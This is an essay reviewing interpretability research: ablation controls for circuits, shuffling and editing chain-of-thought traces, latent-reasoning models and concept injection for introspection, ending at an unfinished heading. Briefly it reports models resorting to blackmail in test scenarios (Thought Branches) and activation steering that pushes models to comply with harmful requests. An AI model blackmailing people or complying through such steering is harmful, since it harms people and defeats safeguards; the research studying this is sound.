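Suppose a researcher tests each possible circuit by setting everything outside it to 0. Three circuits work perfectly: A alone, B alone, and A and B together. The empty circuit fails whenever X is 1. All three beat the empty circuit, so this comparison can't determine which is correct. Choosing the smallest circuit would rule out the correct one, which contains both components, and still leave a tie between A and B.

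Setting A or B to 1 while X is 0 separates them. An intervention on a component outside a proposed circuit should have no effect according to that circuit, which gives these predictions:

| | Y when X = 0 | Y after setting A to 1 | Y after setting B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 0 | 1 | 1 |

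Only the circuit with both components predicts every result. A and B both produce 1 when X is 1, so setting an activation to 1 amounts to swapping in an activation from another input. Resampling would therefore have revealed the mistake that zeroing missed. If X is 0 or 1 equally often and B's activation comes from a random input, the circuit with only A gives the wrong answer 25% of the time and recovers only half of the loss.

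In this example, the researcher knows which intervention to try. In a large model, redundant pathways may become active only in certain contexts, and nobody has a list of them. When several circuits pass every available test, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all of them.

The same ambiguity occurs in real language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one task, copying a token from earlier in the prompt. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits had different connections, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search with tokens of the same frequency also produced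 different circuits that worked equally well, so different connections alone don't show that a model processes rare and common tokens differently.

To check that their method could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the method found circuits that differed in function as well as structure. The researchers also found that keeping every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, instead of only the connections in the circuit, raised its accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A test that keeps these extra connections can make a circuit look complete because it includes much of the model outside the circuit.

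Different circuits may sometimes reflect different mechanisms, however. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that circuits changed when they used a new batch of similar prompts and when they rephrased the prompts. A better search method substantially reduced the changes between batches. They attribute the changes after rephrasing to the model itself, arguing that different prompt templates tend to activate different circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends separating noise in the search from real changes in the mechanism between inputs. Running each circuit on the prompts used to find the other would help. If both circuits work equally well on both sets of prompts, their different connections are not evidence that the model uses different mechanisms.

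## Shuffling a written chain of thought

To test a circuit, a researcher has to replace activations inside the network. A chain of thought is easier to test because it is ordinary text, which anyone can reorder, cut or rewrite before the model answers. If shuffling the steps leaves the answer unchanged, their order may still have mattered.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, ran this test on three open models: OLMo-3.1-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1-671B. Each model first wrote reasoning traces for three benchmarks. AIME 2025 has 30 competition mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and each model attempted every problem ten times, giving 300 traces per model. CodeElo problems require working programs, and GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options. The researchers then altered each trace, returned it to the model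 that wrote it, and forced an immediate answer by adding "Thus, the answer is" or, for code, the opening of a program.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for OLMo, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek, in that order.

| Trace | AIME 2025 | CodeElo | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0 / 91.3 / 88.7 | 55.9 / 50.3 / 63.5 | 58.1 / 71.2 / 78.8 |
| Lines shuffled | 78.0 / 90.9 / 89.7 | 46.3 / 43.4 / 61.0 | 55.6 / 71.2 / 78.8 |
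| Words shuffled | 77.7 / 62.2 / 89.7 | 0.3 / 31.1 / 27.2 | 48.0 / 55.6 / 69.7 |
| Tokens shuffled | 1.3 / 3.3 / 16.3 | 12.8 / 27.5 / 20.8 | 26.8 / 44.4 / 56.1 |
| No trace | 0 / 4.0 / 0 | 7.6 / 21.8 / 0 | 35.9 / 44.4 / 47.0 |

Shuffling the lines barely changed accuracy on AIME, while shuffling the tokens, which breaks up words, nearly destroyed it. The paper's abstract says that line shuffling lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and the introduction makes the same claim for all three benchmarks. The CodeElo results contradict the introduction, since line shuffling lowered the three models' scores by about 10, 7 and 2 points. Each score has a standard error of up to 2.5 points, so DeepSeek's drop could easily be chance, but OLMo's is hard to dismiss. Line shuffling would also scramble any draft of the program in the trace, which may explain the drops.

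Chen and colleagues also tested a version of OLMo without instruction tuning. It did as well as the tuned version on line-shuffled AIME traces (78.7% against 78.0%), so they attribute the tolerance to shuffling to pretraining. On CodeElo, however, the untuned version lost 15 points, so the two versions do not tolerate shuffling equally well there.

Another null replaced each word with a random one, drawn according to how often words occur in the reasoning. Accuracy on AIME fell to 3.3% or less. Draws from the same trace would have produced much the same collection of words as a word shuffle and should have scored about as well, so the frequencies probably came from many traces pooled together. If so, this null rules out the explanation that any mathematical-sounding text would be enough.

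### The answer is already in the trace

One example in the paper asks for the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which "17" divides "97". The trace shows that b + 7 must divide 56, so b is 21 or 49, and the sum is 70. It states the answer 70 seven times, sometimes on a line that reads only "Thus answer 70.", so the answer is still readable after the lines are shuffled.

A line shuffle changes the order of the lines but keeps every line, including those that state the answer. A high score therefore shows that a model can extract the answer from a disordered trace, but not that order was unnecessary when the model wrote the trace and reached 21 and 49 only after writing 56. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to extraction, although they suggest that models might one day generate their steps in parallel.

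Some of their other conditions help test this reading. For GPT-OSS on AIME, they masked every occurrence of the correct answer, every letter, or both, and sometimes removed the question.

| What the model saw | Original order | Lines shuffled | Cost of shuffling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and full trace | 91.3% | 90.9% | 0.4 |
| Answer masked | 73.3% | 71.3% | 2.0 |
| Letters masked | 96.0% | 90.6% | 5.4 |
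| Letters and answer masked | 68.1% | 51.8% | 16.3 |
| Letters masked, question removed | 92.8% | 54.0% | 38.8 |

Masking the answer lowered accuracy by 18 points, so the model often relied on copying it from the trace. But the model still solved 73% of the problems, and shuffling the lines as well lowered accuracy by only 2 more points, so copying cannot be the whole explanation. However, masking turns "21+49 = 70" into "21+49 = ■", which leaves only a single addition to do, and shuffling the lines keeps that line intact. A stricter test would also mask the last few steps that lead to the answer.

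Shuffling hurt performance much more after the letters were removed. Without words such as "answer" to label the numbers, the model may rely on the order of the lines to identify the final one. How well the model tolerates shuffling on AIME therefore depends partly on how clearly the trace labels its final answer.

Masking all the digits reduced accuracy to zero, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that numbers are essential. But masking the digits also removes the calculations and the answer, so it is little different from giving the model no trace.

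They also inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the true answer appeared. Accuracy stayed at 91.3% for intact traces and fell from 90.9% to 86.3% for line-shuffled ones, so the model was evidently not just choosing the most frequent number. Still, 123 is easy to reject because it is the same for every problem and usually unrelated to the calculation. A number from the trace, such as 49, would have been a harder test.

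### When the model reasons afresh

Chen and colleagues forced immediate answers because models that were allowed to write freely could reason afresh instead of relying on the trace. When free to write, OLMo solved 28% of the AIME problems with no trace and DeepSeek solved 46%, but both scored zero when forced to answer immediately. A model that succeeds with a damaged trace may therefore not have used the trace. The problem was even worse for OLMo on CodeElo, where it scored 49% with no trace and 55% with an intact one, so almost any damage to the trace would have looked harmless.

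Forced answering does not remove this confound completely. A program takes many tokens to write, so a model can do some of the work while writing it, and GPT-OSS solved 22% of the CodeElo problems without a trace even when forced to answer. Each benchmark therefore needs its own no-trace baseline. DeepSeek scored 56% with token-shuffled science traces, only 9 points more than the 47% it scored without any trace.

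Forced answering also prevents the model from using its steps to write further ones. An experiment in *VERS* (2026), a paper on steering reasoning models, shows that accuracy depends on how the model is made to answer. The model reasoned about 387 questions until four successive requests for its answer gave the same result. Accuracy was 39.5% for returning that answer immediately, 49.4% when the model stopped reasoning but could write out its answer, and about 53% when it kept reasoning. Most of the gain over the immediate answer did not need further reasoning, but further reasoning still added 3.9 points (confidence interval 0.5 to 7.3).

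### What other edits keep

In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested written reasoning with four edits, each of which preserves something different: truncating the text, inserting mistakes, paraphrasing it, and replacing it with filler tokens. They found that models' reliance on the text varied greatly from task to task.

| Edit | Keeps | Changes | Rival explanation it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
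| Truncation | The early steps, word for word | The length, the later steps and usually the stated answer | The early steps were enough |
| Inserted error | The rest of the text | One step, and its consistency with the others | The model ignores what the step says |
| Filler tokens | The length, and so the room for extra computation | All the content | Extra computation explains the benefit |
| Paraphrase | The meaning | The wording | The exact wording carries information |
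| Line shuffle | The content of each line | The order of the lines | The lines work equally well in any order |
| Changed value, then free writing | Everything before the change | One value and whatever the model builds on it | The model would reach the same answer anyway |

Replacing a trace with filler is the right null for the claim that the trace helps because of its content. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes how Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed in 2024 that strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. Any useful computation then took place in the hidden vectors, not in the text. Better performance with a trace than without one therefore doesn't by itself show that the words matter. But a model may fail with dots because it never learned to use them.

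Paraphrasing a chain of thought can change more than its wording. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited correct traces from nine models and let each model continue. The models usually recovered from random characters, irrelevant Wikipedia text and false statements, often after writing "Wait". Paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently, even though a check of 100 paraphrases found that they preserved the meaning. It also removed expressions of doubt. In the text that followed, 7.6% of sentences expressed doubt, compared with 15.3% in unedited traces, and most models wrote much less. From the loss of accuracy alone, a researcher might have concluded that the original wording contained a hidden code.

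Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, prefer shuffling to truncation and inserted errors because shuffling keeps the content of each step. Their score measures how much less probable the original answer becomes when the steps are out of order. They used this score and others, including some based on truncation, as extra rewards in training a small model, Gemma-3-4B. The truncation rewards backfired, because the model learned to write traces of about 350 tokens or fewer, with a smaller share of informative steps, compared with 1,890 tokens when it was rewarded only for correct answers. With the shuffling reward, it wrote 1,762 tokens and solved 46.8% of unfamiliar logic problems and games, against 41.8% with the reward for correct answers alone.

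That makes shuffling a better training signal than truncation, but not necessarily a purer measure of reliance. Yu and colleagues inserted a sentence that gave away the answer at different points in the trace. The shuffling score ranged from 0.07 to 0.12, the truncation score from 0.25 to 0.68, and the inserted-error score from 0.36 to 0.54. They conclude that shuffling is the least sensitive to content. However, the scores are on different scales, and the shuffling score varied proportionally more than the inserted-error score. Its highest value was 1.7 times its lowest, compared with 1.5 times for inserted errors.

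A shuffle is also uninformative if the test statistic is insensitive to order. *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026) examined methods that generate several solutions and use the model's confidence to select one. Shuffling the sentences or cutting off the last steps barely changed how often these methods selected a correct answer. This is evidence that the confidence scores do not track the order of the steps, but it does not show that order was irrelevant to producing the solutions.

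Order can matter during training too. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on synthetic school mathematics with traces that a program could check. Models trained on traces from unrelated problems still correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar kinds, though they never wrote a valid trace. Shuffling 10% of the tokens in part of each training trace did little harm, but heavier shuffling made the models progressively worse at generalising. The paper notes that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

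### Steps with little effect on an immediate answer

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported that many steps have little causal effect on the model's answer. The researchers slightly changed the numbers in one step, asked for the answer immediately, and measured the change in the probability of the model's original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier numbers changed too, then averaged the two effects. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.88 in one case and from 0.40 to 0.20 in the other, the step's score is (0.02 + 0.20)/2 = 0.11.

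On a mathematics benchmark, more than 30% of the steps written by the model Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. Zhao and colleagues overstate the result when they call such steps decorative, because the model had to answer before it could build on them. Early in a trace, the correct answer may be improbable whatever the step contains. In the number-base problem, changing 56 when it first appears might hardly affect an immediate answer, although most later lines depend on that number.

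Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, but this again tested how a model reads a finished trace. The paper's training experiment is better evidence about how a model writes one. After learning from 300 pruned traces, the model Nemotron3-Nano-30B used 488 tokens per problem instead of 732 and still scored 88%. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but about 66% of the tokens remained. At least some of the reasoning was therefore also unnecessary during generation.

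### Changing a value and letting the model continue

To test whether a model uses a written step to produce later ones, a researcher has to change the step and let the model continue writing.

1. Take a trace that the model wrote and choose an intermediate value that the later steps need.
2. Change the value, delete everything after it, and calculate the answer that should now follow.
3. Let the model continue, and repeat this many times.
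4. Do the same with the unedited text, and with an equally noticeable edit that leaves the value unchanged.

In the number-base problem, the researcher could change 56 to 48. The divisors of 48 above 16 are 24 and 48, so the bases would be 17 and 41 and the answer would be 58. Replacing 56 with "7 × 8" would disturb the text in a similar way but should still lead to 70. An answer of 58 is much better evidence than an arbitrary wrong answer, because a general disturbance is unlikely to produce it.

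If the model still answers 70, the result is ambiguous. The model may have ignored the written value, used the text to find the mistake, or solved the problem again from the question, which is still in the prompt.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used this design without the controls in its last step. They changed one step in each trace that had led to a correct answer, cut the trace there, and counted how often the model continued to a wrong answer. For Gemma-2-9B, the results depended strongly on the task.

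| Edit | Easy school mathematics | Hard multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

The misleading statements show roughly how often a disturbance alone makes the model fail on the hard task. Changing the calculation caused far more failures, so the written values mattered on that task. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with errors from changed calculations rising from about 12% to 78%. A model trained for reasoning carried fewer errors forward.

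Jia and Mu conclude that models don't use their written reasoning on easy tasks. They argue that making the model continue the trace, instead of asking for the answer in a new turn, prevents it from solving the problem again. But the original question is still available to the model, which can quickly redo an easy problem.

The two designs also give conflicting results about which steps matter most. Jia and Mu found that early errors in the trace led to wrong answers in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for late errors. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tended to have the larger effect. One would expect this if an early step mainly influences the steps after it, while a late step influences the answer directly.

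*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which each edit implies exactly one correct output. In one task, a model marks a chemistry answer against a list of true-or-false items that determine the grade. Qwen3-235B, the largest model tested, gave the grade implied by the edited list 83% of the time. In another, the model predicts a program's output using a step-by-step record of the program's execution. When the researchers changed a value in that record, Qwen3-235B followed the edit only 17% of the time. The program was still in the prompt, so the model could ignore the edit and work out the right output directly, which is not necessarily a fault.

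An edit can change how much the model relies on the text. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in written steps, then changed a digit in one of the intermediate values. If "511 + 30" becomes "611 + 30", a model that uses the written number should continue with 641. Across five steps, the model followed such edits 39.3% of the time on average. When it could write freely after the edit, it usually pointed out the error and corrected it.

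Kang and colleagues then examined one step at which the model followed the edit only 21.1% of the time. When they forced it to use attention patterns recorded from other, unedited addition problems, the rate rose to 73.3%. When they instead used patterns from other problems that contained edits, as a control, the rate was 14.7%. Both conditions imposed foreign attention patterns, so that disturbance cannot explain the rise. The edit had evidently caused the model to direct its attention away from the changed number. A model that does not follow an edit may therefore still rely heavily on the unedited step, much as backup components can hide the importance of an ablated one. The effect was weaker at most other steps, and three-digit addition is easy enough for the model to do without writing anything down.

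Using text that the model could have written itself can reduce this problem. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied scenarios in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. Inserting handwritten sentences of doubt or ethical concern had little effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself generated at the same point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. Deleted ideas often reappeared later in the trace, so the researchers kept resampling until they no longer did. Without this precaution, a step can seem unimportant only because the model wrote it again later.

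They also moved reasoning from one prompt to another without introducing an error. For 40 multiple-choice questions, they selected traces in which a model had followed a misleading hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the same model the opening sentences of each trace, and let it continue 100 times. The more sentences they transferred, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, so the written text carried the hint's influence.

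## Hidden reasoning steps compared with models that lack them

Some models do much of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves no text to shuffle or edit. An ordinary language model turns its final hidden vector into a token and reads that token back in as its next input. A latent reasoning model skips the token and feeds the vector itself back in, a fixed number of times (six in most of the experiments below), before it writes an answer. Each of these vectors is a latent thought. In the simplest version, the thought at step t is

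hₜ = F(question, h₁, ..., hₜ₋₁),

where F is the whole network. Researchers call this feedback recurrence.

Two training methods dominate the research. Coconut (2024) starts with written solutions and replaces more of the written steps with latent thoughts at each stage of training. CODI (2025) trains a latent-thought model to match the hidden states of a model that writes out its steps. Both papers reported patterns that looked like reasoning.

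Shibo Hao and colleagues, who developed Coconut, tested it on puzzles in which statements such as "Every wug is a dax" link made-up categories into a branching graph. They stopped the model after k thoughts, made it continue from the word "Every", and recorded the probability of each category k links from the start. The probability was spread over several categories at first, then narrowed to those that led to the target. Hao and colleagues interpreted this as a breadth-first search, which examines everything one link away, then everything two links away, and so on.

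Zhenyi Shen and colleagues, who developed CODI, passed its hidden reasoning steps through the layer that normally chooses the next token. On arithmetic problems, the resulting tokens often matched intermediate results from the written solution, such as the 8 in 3 + 5 = 8. The researchers interpreted the hidden steps as a scratchpad.

### Controls that lack one ingredient

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, built Coconut and CODI models from GPT-2 and compared them with four controls.

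| Control | Keeps | Lacks | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause-token model | Coconut's format, curriculum and thought positions | Recurrence: each position starts from a learned vector that is the same for every question | The curriculum and the extra positions produce the pattern |
| Disturbed-curriculum model | Recurrence and the number of thoughts | The orderly curriculum: 30% of training steps come from another stage | The order of training shapes the pattern |
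| Chain-of-thought GPT-2 | Training on the task with written steps | Any training with latent thoughts | Learning the task is enough |
| Plain GPT-2 | The original weights and the same readout | Any training on the task | The readout itself creates the pattern |

The first three can do the tasks to some extent, unlike a network with random weights. The next table gives the percentage of graphs in which the most probable category was one that led to the target.

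| Model | No thoughts | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 63.8 | 63.2 | 85.2 | 92.9 |
| Pause-token model | 65.1 | 71.6 | 88.6 | 97.3 |
| Disturbed-curriculum model | 90.7 | 89.1 | 86.6 | 70.9 |
| Chain-of-thought GPT-2 | 84.2 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 70.3 |
| Plain GPT-2 | 81.3 | 55.6 | 51.3 | 57.7 |

The pause-token model shows the same rise and the same narrowing of probabilities as Coconut, although it has no recurrence. The disturbed-curriculum model has recurrence but shows the opposite trend. In GPT-2, the pattern therefore follows the curriculum more closely than the recurrence. When Aswal and colleagues repeated the experiment with the larger model Llama-3.2-1B, the pause-token model again matched Coconut, but the disturbed-curriculum model no longer showed the opposite trend.

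Plain GPT-2 solves only 2.4% of the puzzles, yet it ranked a correct category first in 81.3% of graphs when the candidates were one link away. A high score on this measure is therefore weak evidence of search. The early spread is also less impressive than it sounds, because with zero or one thought Coconut gave the candidates a combined probability that rounds to zero.

The scratchpad pattern also appeared in controls. Averaged over all positions, the tokens read from CODI's thoughts matched an intermediate result 41.5% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the pause-token model, 28.2% for chain-of-thought GPT-2 and 0.4% for plain GPT-2. CODI's match rate alternated sharply between 70% to 75% at one position and about 0.5% at the next. Chain-of-thought GPT-2 alternated too, but only between about 40% and 10%. The controls therefore account for the readable numbers better than for the sharp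 alternation, which might still come from CODI's training. But the CODI version of Llama did not alternate this way.

Aswal and colleagues also argue that the thoughts do not form an ordered scratchpad, because the third thought, for example, rarely matches the third written step. This test is too strict for CODI, because if every other thought holds a result, the third thought should match the second step.

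A stronger objection is that readability does not track accuracy. In the Llama models, Coconut solved only 33.2% of the arithmetic problems, although its thoughts matched intermediate results 72.5% of the time. The disturbed-curriculum model solved 51.7% with a match rate of 9.0%, which was lower than plain Llama's 30.7%.

### Removing the thoughts

Aswal and colleagues then removed all the thoughts at test time. Each cell gives accuracy with the thoughts, then without them.

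| Model | Graph puzzles, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 → 97.8 | 35.7 → 7.7 | 33.2 → 12.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 → 80.0 | 41.8 → 25.6 | 44.6 → 23.5 |
| Pause-token model | 95.4 → 95.6 | 26.4 → 21.4 | 26.8 → 3.9 |
| Disturbed-curriculum model | 96.0 → 91.8 | 30.8 → 39.1 | 51.7 → 49.4 |

Coconut does not need its thoughts for the graph puzzles, the task on which they seemed to show a search. On arithmetic, the GPT-2 version of Coconut lost 28 points without its thoughts, while the pause-token model, whose thoughts involve no recurrence, lost only 5. This suggests that Coconut's recurrence contributes something in GPT-2. In Llama, however, the pause-token model lost 23 points, slightly more than Coconut. A large loss is therefore not strong evidence by itself that the thoughts matter, since it may only mean that the model had learned to use the extra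 positions or was never trained to answer without them.

The disturbed-curriculum model may have improved because, without thoughts, it writes its reasoning out. Early stages of Coconut's curriculum contain written steps, and this model kept returning to other stages throughout training. Its score of 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of chain-of-thought GPT-2. Inspecting its output would show whether it does write out its reasoning. The gain did not recur in Llama.

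### Causal tracing and graded use

If accuracy survives the removal of the thoughts, the model may still use them when they are there, because another route can take over in their absence. Aswal and colleagues therefore also used causal tracing. They patched activations from a run on one question into a run on a second question with a different answer, and scored the result as

1 − (distance after patching / distance before patching),

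where the distance measures how far the predictions are from those of the first run.

A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the first run's predictions. For Coconut on arithmetic, patching all the thoughts reduced the average distance from 10.16 to 3.17, a score of 1 − 3.17/10.16 = 0.69. Patching the entire question scored 0.52. On the graph puzzles, patching the thoughts scored 0.07 and patching the question scored 0.90.

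The pause-token model, which has no recurrence, again serves as the baseline. Patching its thought positions on arithmetic gives a score of 0.43. Those positions gather information from the question through attention, so restoring them also restores some of that information. Only the 0.26 by which Coconut's score of 0.69 exceeds this baseline could be due to recurrence.

Aswal and colleagues compared the directions in each thought to which the model's error was most sensitive with the same number of random directions. On arithmetic, removing the sensitive directions cut Coconut's accuracy from 35.7% to 9.2%, while removing random ones left it at 34.6%. On the graph puzzles, removing either set changed nothing. But multiplying the thoughts' component along the sensitive directions by 100 changed 34.4% of the answers, compared with 1.2% for random directions.

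The paper concludes that latent thoughts influence the answer to different degrees depending on the task, rather than being simply used or bypassed. The arithmetic results support this well. The graph results show only that perturbing the thoughts can change the answer. The sensitive component normally makes up about 2.6% of a thought's length, so multiplying it by 100 adds a vector more than twice as long as the whole thought. At a factor of 10, only 0.2% of answers changed. The random directions are at least a demanding comparison, because a thought's component along 12 random directions out of 768 should be about five times as long as the sensitive component.

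### Is a retrained model a fair null?

A retrained control may solve the task in a different way from the model it is meant to test. The pause-token model solves 95.4% of the graph puzzles, so it must distinguish paths that reach the target from paths that do not. It might do so by searching across its layers, while Coconut searches across its recurrent steps. The control would then also contain a search and lack only the recurrence that was proposed as its cause. It would be a fair null for the claim that the pattern reveals recurrence, but not for the claim that it reveals a search. A better null for the second claim would be a model trained to solve the puzzles by another known method, such as working backwards from the target. If the readout still showed a forward search in that model, the readout could not be trusted.

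The match is also imperfect because CODI was trained by adjusting a small set of added weights, whereas the other models had all their weights retrained. No control differs from CODI only in lacking its matching of hidden states. The confidence intervals come from resampling the test questions, so they leave out differences between training runs, which could be large given how much the disturbed-curriculum model changed between GPT-2 and Llama.

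### Dummy, swapped and zeroed thoughts

Replacing the thoughts inside a single trained model avoids the problem of alternative solutions, but the replacement can disturb the model. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, tried to separate this disturbance from the effect of losing the thoughts' content. They studied four models that answer questions about images, whose latent thoughts are supposed to represent intermediate pictures, such as a close-up of the relevant region. They replaced the thoughts with noise, zeros or a region of an unrelated image, or skipped them. For every model on two benchmarks, at least one of these changes left accuracy within two percentage points of normal.

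On a third benchmark, one version of the model Monet scored 76% with its own thoughts, 41% with zeros in their place, and 78% with no thoughts. The test with zeros alone would have made the thoughts seem essential. Thoughts made from the correct close-up raised the score only to 77%, so poor thoughts were not limiting the model's score.

Viveiros and colleagues also checked that their test could detect hidden reasoning steps that affect the model's answers. They retrained the model LanteRn on images with the relevant region masked, so that only the hidden steps contained information about that region.

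| Thoughts at test time | Trained on normal images | Trained on masked images |
|---|---|---|
| Made from the correct close-up | 79% | 75% |
| Made from an unrelated image | 78% | 61% |
| Noise | 79% | 59% |
| Separate model trained with pause tokens | 79% | 59% |

The drop in the right-hand column makes the flat results in the left-hand column much more convincing. The model could use its latent thoughts but did not need them when the image already contained the same information. In another task, about rotated shapes, accuracy was 86% with correct thoughts but only 33% with the model's own, no better than a pause-token model's 34%. A model can therefore learn to rely on latent thoughts and still fail to produce useful ones.

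For text, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped Coconut's thoughts between multiple-choice questions and did the same with written reasoning. In LLaMA 3 8B, swapping the written reasoning reduced accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%, while swapping the thoughts left it at 61%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the thoughts are placeholders. However, swapping the thoughts changed 17.9% of the answers, so accuracy alone doesn't capture all of their influence. The models had also been trained on logic puzzles but tested on general knowledge, where the thoughts may never have been useful.

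They also pushed the hidden reasoning steps along a direction meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. In LLaMA 3 8B, this worked for 5% of requests, compared with 50% when they pushed the written reasoning. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the gap was much smaller (9.6% against 11.9%), so the contrast is less general than the paper suggests.

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one latent thought at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI models of three sizes. In several models this changed 10% to 20% or more of the answers to arithmetic problems, but usually fewer than 10% of the answers to commonsense questions. Thoughts in the middle of the sequence often mattered most. Written steps mainly influenced the next step, while latent thoughts often skipped the next thought and influenced a later one, sometimes the last. This fits Aswal and colleagues' finding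 that influence depends on the task, although zeroing also disturbs the model, as Monet's results show.

Li and colleagues also stopped the models early and counted a question as solved by step k if the answer had been correct at any step up to k. This measure needs its own null baseline because it cannot fall as k increases. On five-option questions, a model that guessed independently at random at each of six steps would score about 74% (1 − 0.8⁶).

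### A transferred plan or a transferred answer

If latent thoughts contain the reasoning for a question, moving them to another question should transfer some of that reasoning. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) transplanted whole sequences of latent thoughts between problems in models with up to 8 billion parameters. They report that the transplants pushed the model towards the answer to the donor problem, an effect they call "plan transfer".

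Their numbers give this only weak support. Transplanting thoughts from another problem changed 2.5% of the answers, compared with 95% for transplanting written reasoning. They also report a "directional" score of 48.3% for the thoughts and 30% for the written reasoning. If this is the share of cases in which the donor's answer became more likely, then 48.3% is close to chance. Removing all the thoughts changed 10.7% of the answers, so removing them had more effect than replacing them with another problem's thoughts. One would expect this if much of what the thoughts provide is the same for every problem.

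Swapping thoughts between problems is a clearer test when the problems differ in a known way. In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) changed one number in each problem and inserted the model's thoughts for the changed version into the original. The model then gave the changed version's answer in 7% of pairs for Coconut and 32% for CODI, compared with 97% for written reasoning. The rates are lower partly because some of the inserted thoughts were wrong, so they don't directly measure how often the model ignored the thoughts. In an early version of Ouali and colleagues' latent model, the rate was 40% overall but 91% among pairs that the model solved correctly before the swap.

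This test can detect a transferred answer but not a transferred plan, because both versions of the problem have the same plan. Distinguishing a transferred plan from a transferred answer requires a donor problem whose plan differs from the recipient's. For example, the recipient problem could ask for 6 + 2, while one donor asks for 5 × 3 and another for 20 − 5, both of which equal 15.

| What the thoughts transfer | After the 5 × 3 donor | After the 20 − 5 donor |
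|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 8 |
| The answer | 15 | 15 |
| The plan, applied to 6 and 2 | 12 | 4 |

The most informative null is therefore a donor with the same answer but a different plan. If both donors have the same effect, their shared answer is enough to explain it. An answer of 8 remains ambiguous, because the word "sum" is still in the question and may override a plan that did transfer.

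Two recent papers use further controls that would suit this test. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) swaps thoughts between images and compares the result with two controls. One is a sham swap that puts a model's own thoughts back, which reveals any damage from the procedure itself. The other uses thoughts from an unrelated image, which shows the effect of a general disturbance. *The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) transplants written reasoning and includes a donor text with its tokens in random order. The equivalent for latent thoughts would be to shuffle the donor's vectors. If a shuffled sequence still produced 15, a single vector probably carried the answer, and the order of the thoughts would not be needed to explain the transfer.

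## Can a model report its own internal states? Controls for input cues and general disturbance

Researchers who swap latent thoughts between problems infer what the thoughts contain from the model's subsequent answers. A more direct approach is to change a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using a technique called concept injection.

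1. Choose a word, such as "bread", and record the model's activation at one layer just before it replies to "Tell me about bread."
2. Subtract the average activation for the same request with other words. The difference is the concept vector.
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and that some trials are controls.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about, while adding a multiple of the concept vector to its activations.

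A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and correctly named the concept. Without the requirement about order, a model could write "bread" for no reason and then infer from its own text that something was wrong. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength.

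| Control | Result | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | No false reports in 100 trials | The model always claims to detect something |
| Random vectors, at about four times the usual strength | Reports in 9 of 100 trials | Any disturbance produces a report |
| Concept vectors during unrelated yes-or-no questions | No increase in "yes" answers | Injection makes the model say yes |
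| A prompt that lets the model discuss any concept if it detects nothing | Detection in 18% of 50 trials | The model says yes so that it can mention the concept |

Zero false reports in 100 trials is still compatible with a true false-report rate of up to about 3%. The random vectors show that a small arbitrary disturbance is not enough to trigger a report. But the vector doesn't need a clear meaning, since reversed concept vectors, which have no obvious meaning, worked about as well as the originals at a suitable strength. The words the model named in response to the reversed vectors followed no visible pattern.

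### Does injection just make a model say yes?

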